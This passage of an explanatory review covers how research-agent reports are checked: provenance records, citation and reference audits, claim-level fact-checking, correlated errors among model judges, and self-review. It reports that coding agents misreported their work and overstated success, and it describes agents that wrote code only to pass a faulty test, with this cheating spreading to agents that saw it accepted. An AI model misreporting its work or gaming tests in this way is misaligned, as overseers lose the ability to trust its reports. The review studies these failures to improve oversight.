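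AgentTrails first looks for exact matches. If one tool call returns a file name, address or identifier and a later call uses it, the program links the two. It then looks for weaker signs of a link, such as a shared value or search term, and stores these as candidate links. Finally, a language model can propose changes to the graph. The program accepts a change only if it refers to steps that exist, respects their order and fits the graph's format. Users can still tell the three kinds of link apart, so they can give more weight to an exact match than to a model's suggestion.

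In the stroke example, the link between a search and a subagent's visit to a page would be exact if the subagent opened the address that the search had returned. If "12%" appeared in both a retrieved page and the final report, that match would be only a candidate link.

Wu and colleagues marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten logs as a first standard for testing the method. They describe the early results as promising, but the full evaluation is still under way. *Atlas* (2026) cites an expert evaluation of a tool of this kind, which suggested that structured records are easier to interpret than raw logs. A rebuilt record can't recover what the log never contained, so if the log kept only a page's address, the passage behind a claim may be gone.

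### Unreliable records, changing pages and costs

An agent can make false entries in its own record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) examined real conversations in which coding agents admitted misreporting their work. Some had misreported what they observed, and others had attributed a statement to the wrong evidence. The most common fault was overstating success. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out the problem. Cases that agents admitted can't show how often misreporting happens, and research agents may behave differently from coding agents. Still, an entry such as "passage supports claim: passed" could be misreported in the same way if the agent that wrote the claim also filled in the field.

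*Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) proposes that no agent approve its own work. In its design, a script copies every number from its source into the text, so no agent retypes it. The system also seals its history at named points so a reader can check any reported state against it. These measures protect the record better than the reasoning, because a script can insert a correct number into a misleading sentence. They also appear to be uncommon, as Wang and colleagues found few reports of logs that reveal tampering.

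Web pages change, so an address and a date may not be enough to recover what an agent read. A saved copy solves this, and a hash, a short code computed from the file, makes later comparison easy because changing even one character almost certainly produces a different code. But a new advertisement changes the hash just as a corrected result does. Comparing the stored passage with the current page is more informative, although it would miss a retraction notice elsewhere on the page. When a source changes, links between claims and sources limit the work of updating. In Wu's tests, ClaimWriter carried changed facts into the revised report more often than other updating methods, and at lower cost.

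Text takes little storage. At about four characters per token, the 500,000 tokens that ten subagents might read would fill about 2 megabytes. Private material is harder to keep. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends that systems be able to redact sensitive content, delete it after a set time, or keep only a summary of its origin. If the stroke data came from confidential patient files, any of these could remove the passage that a later checker needs.

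Reading the records takes far more effort than storing them. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators each read 20 complete research runs, which averaged about 155 actions and 286 claims. One pass through all 20 took 25 to 50 hours, or 75 minutes to two and a half hours per run, while Google's research agent can run for at most an hour. Rasheed and colleagues argue that checking must take much less effort than producing the research, and that graphs achieve this by making records searchable. But their evidence on efficiency comes mainly from systems that use graphs to solve tasks, so the effort graphs would save auditors has yet to be measured.

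Even an accurate and complete record doesn't prove a claim, because the source itself may be wrong. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of financial agents, therefore judges support and truth separately. It counts a claim as "grounded" if the record of the run backs it, even if the agent was repeating a tool's mistake. But between 43% and 91% of the claims without such backing turned out to be true when the auditors looked for outside evidence, so a missing record is a reason to look for a source before deleting the claim.

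## Checking that a citation exists and supports its claim

Recording a claim's source makes the claim easier to check, but a program, a model or a person still has to run the checks. Seven checks apply to a cited claim, and the later ones usually take more work. The table illustrates them with the claim that a drug "cuts strokes by 12%". Each invented example passes the check in its own row and all those above it, and every example except the last fails the next check.

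| Check | Example |
|---|---|
| The source exists | The trial is real, but the reference gives the wrong authors and year. |
| Its details are right | The reference is correct, but the link returns an error. |
| It can be opened | The link opens the paper in the reference, which is about knee surgery. |
| It is relevant | The paper is the stroke trial, but the trial covered only patients over 75. |
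| It supports the claim | A news article gives the 12% figure for all ages, but the journalist had overlooked the age limit. |
| It is reliable | A well-run trial found the reduction at all ages, but larger trials later showed that the drug has no effect. |
| The claim is true | The larger trials confirm the reduction. |

Running the checks that take little compute first avoids wasting a model call on a page that doesn't exist. But a citation that fails one check may still pass later ones. A reference with the wrong year may still lead to a paper that supports the claim, and a dead link may once have led to a good source.

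For this reason, the judging model in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, gives separate verdicts on the citation and the fact. It judges the citation using only the sources the report cited, but can use any evidence it receives to judge the fact. If a page fails to download, the model is not allowed to count the failure as a contradiction.

### Looking up links and references

A program can test a link by requesting the page and reading the server's reply. A "404" reply means the server found no page at that address. It doesn't show whether the page once existed or a model made up the address.

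In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) added a second lookup in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead link as stale if the archive held any copy of the page, and as hallucinated if it held none. Across ten models and research agents, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% of all links were hallucinated by this definition.

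Google's research agent, then based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate on both measures. Of the links from OpenAI's agent, 10.1% were dead but only 3.5% had no archived copy, so most of its dead links had once led to real pages. The two agents combined had a higher hallucination rate than eight models with ordinary web search (10.7% against 4.8%). But Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, so the gap mostly reflects that one product.

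Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as lower bounds, but the rates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as hallucinated. In a separate test on questions from 32 fields, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links in mathematics were dead, compared with 17.4% in healthcare, where a missing source can do more harm.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. The researchers packaged the two lookups as urlhealth, a program that a model can run on its own links before it answers. On 435 questions, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify about a fifth of the final links from GPT-5.1 and Claude, often because of paywalls, timeouts or sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of unclassified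 links in a browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran urlhealth but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds.

This experiment tested only whether the links worked. A model that replaces a dead link with a live one may have found a better source, or only a page that loads but doesn't support the claim.

Scholarly references need further lookups, because a reference can combine a real title with the wrong authors. Many papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the publisher's page, and a program can check that the DOI works. It can also search catalogues such as Crossref and OpenAlex for the title and compare the authors, year and journal. Peer reviewers don't reliably do this. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit by the company GPTZero that found fabricated references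 in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

HALLMARK is a test for tools that check references. It contains 2,526 references, of which 1,036 are real and the rest have one of 14 kinds of fault. One lookup can expose an invented DOI, but detecting a real paper assigned to the wrong conference requires comparing several details. The hardest faults for a person to find include invented papers that look plausible and titles that differ from a real one by a word or two.

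Kim and colleagues compared 13 tools on 1,119 of these references. One tool only looked up DOIs, and the other 12 were language models working from memory. The share of real references they wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%.

### Why most alarms can be false

When fabricated references are rare, a tool with a 4.3% false-alarm rate can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a conference checks 1,000 references, of which 20 (2%) are fabricated. A tool that catches 90% of the fabricated references flags 18 of them. With a 4.3% false-alarm rate, it also flags 42 of the 980 real references, so only 18 of its 60 alarms (30%) are correct.

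In general, if *p* is the share of references that are fabricated, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are correct = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

None of the 13 tools combined a 90% detection rate with a 4.3% false-alarm rate. The DOI lookup had the 4.3% false-alarm rate but caught only 21.8% of the faulty references, and every tool that caught about 90% flagged at least 15% of the real ones. The table applies the formula to the measured rates, again assuming that 2% of references are fabricated.

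| Tool | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

The last row shows a two-stage system. A rule-based program, bibtex-updater, settles the references it can and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. The system did best by a wide margin, but Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the benchmark and treat its results as an upper bound.

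With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more faults but also flagged nearly half of the real references. It tended to flag a reference if one database had no match, although every database lacks many real papers. Kim and colleagues suggest flagging a reference only if it is missing from all the databases or its details conflict with a known record. A person can review the doubtful cases.

Recent papers cause a similar problem because they may be missing from a model's training data. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose to 75.9% on references from 2024 and 2025. Rewording the instructions also changed the rates by 10 to 37 percentage points, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 7.2% in May 2026 to 15.4% in September on the same references. Teams that want to use such a tool therefore have to measure its error rates on their own references.

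Fabricated references may be more common inside a research pipeline, which would make a larger share of alarms correct. If 10% of a system's references are fabricated, a checker that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 4.3% of real ones is right in 70% of its alarms. A false alarm also does less harm in a pipeline, where the system only has to search again, than at a conference, where a named author is accused. ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and reported that its automated checker had a significant false-alarm rate.

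Tools' results differ partly because people define "hallucination" differently. A reference to a real paper with the wrong conference name is faulty, but people disagree about whether it is a hallucination, and the definition used changes which tool ranks first. For a reader who wants to find the source, a wrong conference name matters much less than a paper that doesn't exist.

### From a sentence to a verdict

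A lookup can't show whether the source supports the claim. Suppose a report contains this passage: "Researchers tested Drug X in patients over 75. It cut strokes by 12%, and Norway approved it in March." A typical method checks this passage in four steps.

1. *Split the text into claims.* The second sentence contains two: "It cut strokes by 12%" and "Norway approved it in March".
2. *Restore missing context.* "It" becomes "Drug X", the first claim regains its age limit from the sentence before, and "March" gains a year.
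3. *Find the relevant passage.* The checker searches the cited page, or a wider set of documents, for text about each claim.
4. *Judge entailment.* A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.

"Strokes fell by 12% in patients over 75" entails "Drug X cut strokes by 12% in patients over 75" but not "Drug X cuts strokes by 12%". It neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about Norway. A checker needs a separate verdict for claims that a source doesn't address, because the omission isn't evidence that the claim is false.

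Mistakes in the early steps can make the verdict wrong. If the checker drops the age limit in the second step, it will reject a claim that the report stated correctly. Splitting a claim can also remove the word that needs checking. If "Strokes fell because hospitals adopted the drug" is split into "strokes fell" and "hospitals adopted the drug", both statements may be true, but neither includes the causal claim.

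In the third step, the checker may find the claimed number in the source, but reported for something else. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found such misattributed numbers in papers by AI agents. They consider it harder to match a claim to the right entry in the experiment files than to judge whether the entry supports the claim.

The method predates research agents. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) split model-written biographies into single facts and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) used Google searches instead, which extended the method to many more subjects. A 2023 audit of commercial AI search engines found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences the engines wrote.

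Huang and colleagues argue in *DeepFact* that checkers of this kind suit simple facts better than research reports. A claim in a report may depend on details spread across several papers, but the older tools compare it with short search extracts. Checking only the cited source also misses claims without citations, and it can approve a claim whose source is outdated, disputed or chosen because it agrees with the claim.

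Their verifier reads the whole report for context, checks each sentence without splitting it, and searches the wider literature. It rejects a sentence if any part lacks support. It was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE and 14.3 points more accurate than a general research agent adapted for the same task.

To measure accuracy, Huang and colleagues needed to know which claims were correct, and even specialists had trouble judging this. They recruited doctoral-level researchers to judge claims in reports on questions in their own fields. Among these claims, the team hid some that it already knew to be correct or incorrect. One in five of the hidden claims was correct, and the others contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation or a missing qualification.

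The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four fifths of these claims had planted errors, so the specialists misjudged at least 24% of the errors, even if they also misjudged every correct claim.

The specialists' accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI verifiers challenged the existing verdicts with evidence and the specialists decided each dispute. People may therefore be better at ruling on a disagreement than at checking a complex claim from scratch. However, the specialists and verifiers produced this gain together. Specialists also see a claim only if the verifier disagrees with the current verdict, so a mistake shared by the verifier and the verdict goes uncorrected.

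### Which checks code can settle

Using a language model for every check would be wasteful. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) calls a condition decidable if a fixed procedure can settle it from stated facts without interpretation. Suppose a rule requires a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment.

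Code can check whether a link opens, whether a DOI leads to a record with the same title, and whether a quotation appears word for word on the page. A judge, which may be a model or a person, is usually needed to decide whether the source is relevant and reliable and whether it supports the claim. A number may need both kinds of check, because code can find it in the source but a judge has to confirm what it refers to.

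Rhodes tested whether models can make this division themselves by having four models label 832 conditions as decidable or as requiring judgment. The conditions came from sources including the EU AI Act, guidance from the US financial regulator FINRA, and rules for a working AI agent. The models' agreement ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 on clear cases, where 1 is perfect, but fell to 0.20–0.50 on regulatory text.

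No model was reliably cautious. GPT-4o wrongly labelled 1% of the conditions that needed judgment as decidable in regulatory text, but 71% in the agent's rules. The agent's rules had only 24 such conditions, however. Even when all four models called one of the agent's rules decidable, they were right only 83% of the time, compared with 97% for regulatory text.

Asking a model to compare two dates wastes a model call, but leaving a judgment to code is more dangerous because the program may return "passed" and nobody will look again. If a pipeline accepted "cuts strokes by 12%" because the trial report contained the words "strokes" and "12%", nobody would notice the missing age limit.

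Rhodes therefore uses agreement between models only to nominate conditions for automatic checking. A program must then pass further tests: it must rely on data that the agent can't alter, its result must change when those data change, and its result must stay the same when the record is reworded. For citations, the first requirement would mean comparing a quotation with the downloaded page, not with a copy of the passage supplied by the writing agent.

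Rhodes didn't study citation checks, and the reference labels for the regulatory text came from a language model. Two of the four models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are old, although a newer reasoning model did worse, wrongly labelling 92% of the agent's judgment conditions as decidable. Research pipelines run the same few checks on every claim, so their designers can avoid most of the problem by assigning each check to code or to a judge in advance, instead of leaving the choice to the lead agent.

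### How current systems score

Systems do well on the simpler citation checks but much worse on whether the cited page supports the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions from two benchmarks. A program extracted each sentence with its citations and downloaded the cited pages. A judging model then decided whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The table shows the share of citations that passed each check for six of the models.

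| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who clicks a few links to test such a report will nearly always reach a working page on the right subject, but this is little evidence that the pages support the report's claims. GPT-5.4 had the best links in the table, yet more than half of its citations failed the last check, which tests whether the source supports the claim.

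The researchers call this last measure factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim. A citation fails if the page contradicts the claimed facts, omits them or leaves them uncertain, so a true sentence with the wrong link also fails.

Their way of matching links to sentences may make the scores too low. If a link is at the end of a passage, the program also assigns it to the earlier sentences that have no link, even if the writer meant it only for the last one. The instructions in *CompareDR* treat the links in a passage only as possible citations for its claims. Neither approach can determine which claims the writer meant a link to support, which is one reason to attach sources to claims during the research.

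Onweller and colleagues found that letting models search more made their citations less likely to support their claims. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline occurred as the limit rose from 2 to 10.

They attribute the decline to information overload. Another possible explanation is that models given more material write more specific sentences, which are harder to support. Singha Roy and colleagues measured overstated conclusions instead of single citations, and found hardly any link between these and the number of documents cited. The effect may therefore depend on the model and on what the audit counts.

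Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026), in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, designed a similar audit for investment research and applied it to agents from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity. GPT-5 extracts the claims, and GPT-4.1 compares each one with the page it cites. If a program can't extract the page's text, GPT-4o searches the web for the source. The audit counts numerical claims separately from descriptive ones, and unverifiable claims separately from those missing from their cited sources. The second distinction is useful because a claim missing from its source needs a new citation or a correction, while an unverifiable claim may have to be removed from the report.

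Every audit leaves something out, so a good score on one can hide a failure that another would find.

| Audit | What it checks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Whether a link works or ever worked | Whether the page is relevant |
| HALLMARK | Whether a reference matches a real work | The claim that cites the work |
| Onweller and colleagues | Links, relevance and support | Claims without citations, and whether the source is reliable |
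| Haque and colleagues | Support from the cited source, and whether anyone can verify the claim | Whether the source is reliable |
| Huang and colleagues | Claims against the wider literature | Whether the report's own citation supports the claim |

Checking claims one at a time can also miss conflicting evidence that the report omits.

### Judgments that no source can settle

Comparing a claim with its source is least useful for deciding whether the source deserves trust. A report of a badly designed trial may still exactly support the claim that a treatment "cuts strokes by 12%". A checker can look up some facts about the trial, such as whether the journal has retracted the paper, how many patients took part and whether the researchers assigned them to treatments at random. Someone still has to judge how much a small sample or a high dropout rate weakens the result.

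The same applies to whether a finding is important or new. Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the 24 research systems they examined reported any method for checking novelty. They also rank methods of verifying research results from strongest to weakest. Formal proof checkers come first, because a program confirms every step of a proof. Tests that run code come next, along with physical experiments, and human judgment and a model's opinion are near the bottom. Most claims in a research report about medicine or policy have no equivalent of a proof checker.

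*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models make one judgment of this kind, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark includes 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

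The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even this result is weak evidence of skill. Nearly all the models scored within the range that chance could explain, including some that lead on other tests. The benchmark's designers call for larger and more varied tests.

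Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices 77% of the time in unusually clear cases. Before discussion, the estimated agreement was 53%. It rose to 68% after discussion when the researchers were strongly confident, and to 77% when the benchmark also required a wide gap in scores. On an ordinary pair of proposals, experts may have no settled view for a model to match.

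The test may also understate what people and models can do. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used little text for its reasoning and had no web search. Judging a finished study is a different task because the methods and results are available. Even then, *Just Ask the Model*, which compares GPT-5 Pro's ratings with expert reviews, cites evidence that models bunch their scores together and let one good or bad impression affect their other scores.

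A report's grade can depend as much on the model grading it as on the report itself. Haque and colleagues had financial experts and three models grade research reports on qualities such as depth and coherence. GPT-5 agreed with the experts in 80% of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4 in only 31%. These percentages are rough because the trial covered reports on eight companies, but a pipeline that relied on Claude Sonnet 4 would have received very different grades from one that relied on GPT-5.

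A forecast can be wrong even if its citations for last year's revenue are correct, so its accuracy can only be checked once the actual results are known. Haque and colleagues compared forecasts for large US companies with those results. One firm's professional analysts had an average error of 10.6% on revenue, compared with 18.7% to 24.7% for the four research agents. The agents did much better than the analysts on free cash flow, the cash left after investment, with errors of 9.5% to 18.5% against 51.9%.

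A research pipeline can make quality easier to check by replacing "Is this a good trial?" with narrower questions that can be answered from the trial report. But when Rhodes gave the models a detailed procedure with worked examples, they agreed with one another more often without becoming more accurate. The pipeline can still verify the number of patients, how they were assigned and the dropout rate, and state these beside the claim. A doctor can judge the trial's quality better from those facts than from a model's rating alone.

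## When a second check is independent

Having a second agent check the first agent's work helps only if the second notices mistakes that the first missed. A check is independent if the second agent is unlikely to err where the first did. An accurate second agent may still not be independent. If the first agent gets 5% of its claims wrong and the second accepts every claim, the second is right 95% of the time but catches no mistakes.

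A checker can differ from the author in four ways. The table applies each to the claim that a drug "cuts strokes by 12%".

| What differs | Example | What author and checker may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The author worked from a note; the checker opens the trial report | A tendency to misread the same sentence |
| Model | A model from another company reads the report | Similar training data |
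| Method | A program recalculates the reduction from the patient counts | A mistake in the report's own table |
| Sight of the author's reasoning | The checker gets the claim and the report, but not the author's explanation | The model and its habits |

### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they tend to miss the same errors, the share is higher. With *p* as each checker's miss rate and *ρ* as the correlation between their misses:

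share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%.

| Correlation | Errors both miss | Chance that the second checker misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 80% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

When either of two checkers can block a claim, independent checkers also block more correct claims than correlated ones. If each wrongly rejects 10% of correct claims, together they block 19% when their false alarms are independent and 14.5% when their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5.

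### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, compared with 13% and 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. These percentages leave out how often two models err on the same question, so they are not values of *ρ*, but they do show that agreement between two models is weaker confirmation than it seems.

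Shared mistakes also affect grading. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% to the Qwen model's 41%.

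Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a task close to checking a citation: deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven companies judged 1,000 pairs of statements, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For *k* judges with average correlation *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is:

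effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and by this formula adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had erred independently. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and its best member on 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation.

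Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct and those people often disagreed. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting didn't always select it.

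*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out that an extra vote matters only where it can change the result. It cites a system that uses a different method, a logic program, when five models split three to two. That system would not have helped where all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same wrong answer, because there was no split to trigger the logic program.

*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) measures the value of another verifier as I(Y; V | S), the information its verdict V gives about the right answer Y when the earlier verdicts S are already known. A mediocre verifier that makes unusual mistakes can therefore be more useful than an excellent one that repeats the earlier verdicts. In a simulation with verifiers that were wrong about 36% of the time, a vote of five improved accuracy by 11 percentage points when their errors were independent, but did not improve it when all five made the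 same errors.

In one comparison, the gain from an extra verdict was 0.013 when the same model answered again, 0.046 when the second model came from the same family, and 0.091 when it came from another family. Other statistics in that comparison are hard to reconcile with these gains, so their order is more useful than their sizes. Kohli found almost no benefit from mixing families, with an average correlation of 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. However, Kohli's judges assessed statements that none of them had written, and the choice of model may matter more when one of the candidate judges wrote the statement being checked.

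### Models that check their own work

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the answers a checker accepted minus the accuracy of all the solver's answers. If 60% of a solver's answers are right and 75% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

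Shared blind spots may not fully explain the small gain from self-checking, because some newer models already check themselves while they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for two older families, so fewer errors remained for another round of checking.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output even though they correct the identical error when it comes from someone else. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across the models tested and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models evidently had the knowledge to find many of these errors but didn't use it.

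A new session should therefore help, because the model sees the text without the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 of its own programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The scores combine the share of planted errors found with the share of objections that were correct. A new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But the first review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not reliably different from the new session's score.

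In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a fresh Claude session and a GPT-5.4 session together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude sessions found 64 (42.7%). GPT-5.4's ability may explain much of the difference, since the mixed pair was not reliably better than two GPT-5.4 sessions. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing itself. Every outside model beat every Claude review on the tutorials, but a fresh Claude session did best on code.

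Even Claude and GPT-5.4 did not err independently. Both missed the same 43% of the planted errors, compared with an expected 36% if their misses had been independent, a correlation of about 0.31. This correlation also makes it hard to estimate how many errors remain. Claude alone found 21, GPT-5.4 alone found 29, and both found 35. A standard estimate that assumes independence puts the number missed by both at 21 × 29 / 35, or about 17, but the true number was 65. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows that overlap between agents sets only an upper limit on the share they have found. Estimating what they all missed requires an outside judge to examine a random sample of the items that none of them flagged.

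Song's results come from one researcher's automatic scoring, and the records of the Claude reviews lack the model's raw output. The errors were also planted rather than the author's own mistakes, so the experiment may understate the harm of having a model check its own work.

An independent verdict has little value if the author can ignore it. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) requires a component other than the author to give the verdict and a controlling program to enforce it. If the verdict is only advice, the misunderstanding that caused the error can also lead the author to reject the correction. Afoud and Wu argue that a judge running on the author's model tends either to agree, which adds no information, or to object without grounds. They propose using a stronger judge, or one that answers only narrow questions about supplied evidence, such as whether a passage supports a claim.

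A binding verdict also enforces the checker's mistakes. In the pilot study, which used a small model and 47 runs, one judge rejected all five plans it reviewed because they couldn't guarantee what a search would return, which no revision could have fixed. The design therefore limits the number of rejections. When the system reaches that limit, it must report that it has no accepted answer.

### Three notes and one press release

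Suppose a drug company claims in a press release that its drug "cuts strokes by 12%". A newspaper, a health website and a hospital's news page reprint the release, and three subagents each read a different one of these pages. The lead agent receives three matching notes with different links. This is false corroboration, agreement that comes from a shared origin instead of separate evidence.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 news articles were near-copies of an article in another outlet, usually because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. They then gave four models reports of false claims about invented people, whom the models could know nothing about. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

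| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Repetition clearly made the two small models accept more false claims, and a note saying that the reports shared a source didn't help. The increases for the Gemini models could be chance. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no false claims, but it treated true claims about invented people almost the same way. When it was allowed to answer "unsure", it gave that answer for every false claim with the note. That is better than rejecting the claim, since a claim with one source may well be true.

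*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no method can always distinguish copying from confirmation by looking only at the reports. Three identical notes could come from one press release or from three trials. Bara also had a model write up to 32 reports on the same document and combined them as if they were independent. The estimate's stated range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32, because the range had become far too narrow. When the reports came from 16 different documents, the problem disappeared.

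The lead agent should therefore count distinct origins, not agreeing agents. In this example, it has five notes:

| Note | Page read | Origin of the finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newspaper | First trial, through the press release | 12% fewer strokes |
| 2 | Health website | First trial, through the press release | 12% fewer strokes |
| 3 | Hospital news page | First trial, through the press release | 12% fewer strokes |
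| 4 | Trial report | First trial | 12% fewer strokes in patients over 75 |
| 5 | Another trial report | Second trial | No clear reduction |

Four notes support the drug and one doesn't, but the four all rely on the same trial, so the evidence is one trial for the drug and one against it. Note 4 is still useful because it comes from a separate reading of the first trial, and so includes the age limit that the press release left out. It can't show whether another trial would find the same result.

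An agent can trace pages to their origins by using the provenance records and following each page's links, agency credits and trial registration numbers. Comparing the wording is less reliable. Metales and colleagues' detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded.

Shared mistakes can also reveal copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains that two sources with the same false values are much more likely to be connected than two with the same true values. If two websites both give 21% for a trial that found 12%, one probably copied the other or both copied a third, whereas they may both give 12% because it is correct. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that this method fails when the copied source is accurate.

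Once the lead agent knows which notes share an origin, it can keep one and drop the others, or give the extra notes less weight. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) compares remedies of both kinds. Dropping notes is simpler but can lose information, for example if the newspaper also interviewed a doctor who had no part in the trial.

### When agents copy one another's conduct

Agents can also influence each other's behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. The agents were required to report such a problem and forbidden to write code just to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

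A correct verdict on one agent's work doesn't ensure that the next agent will behave well. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents where no work carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

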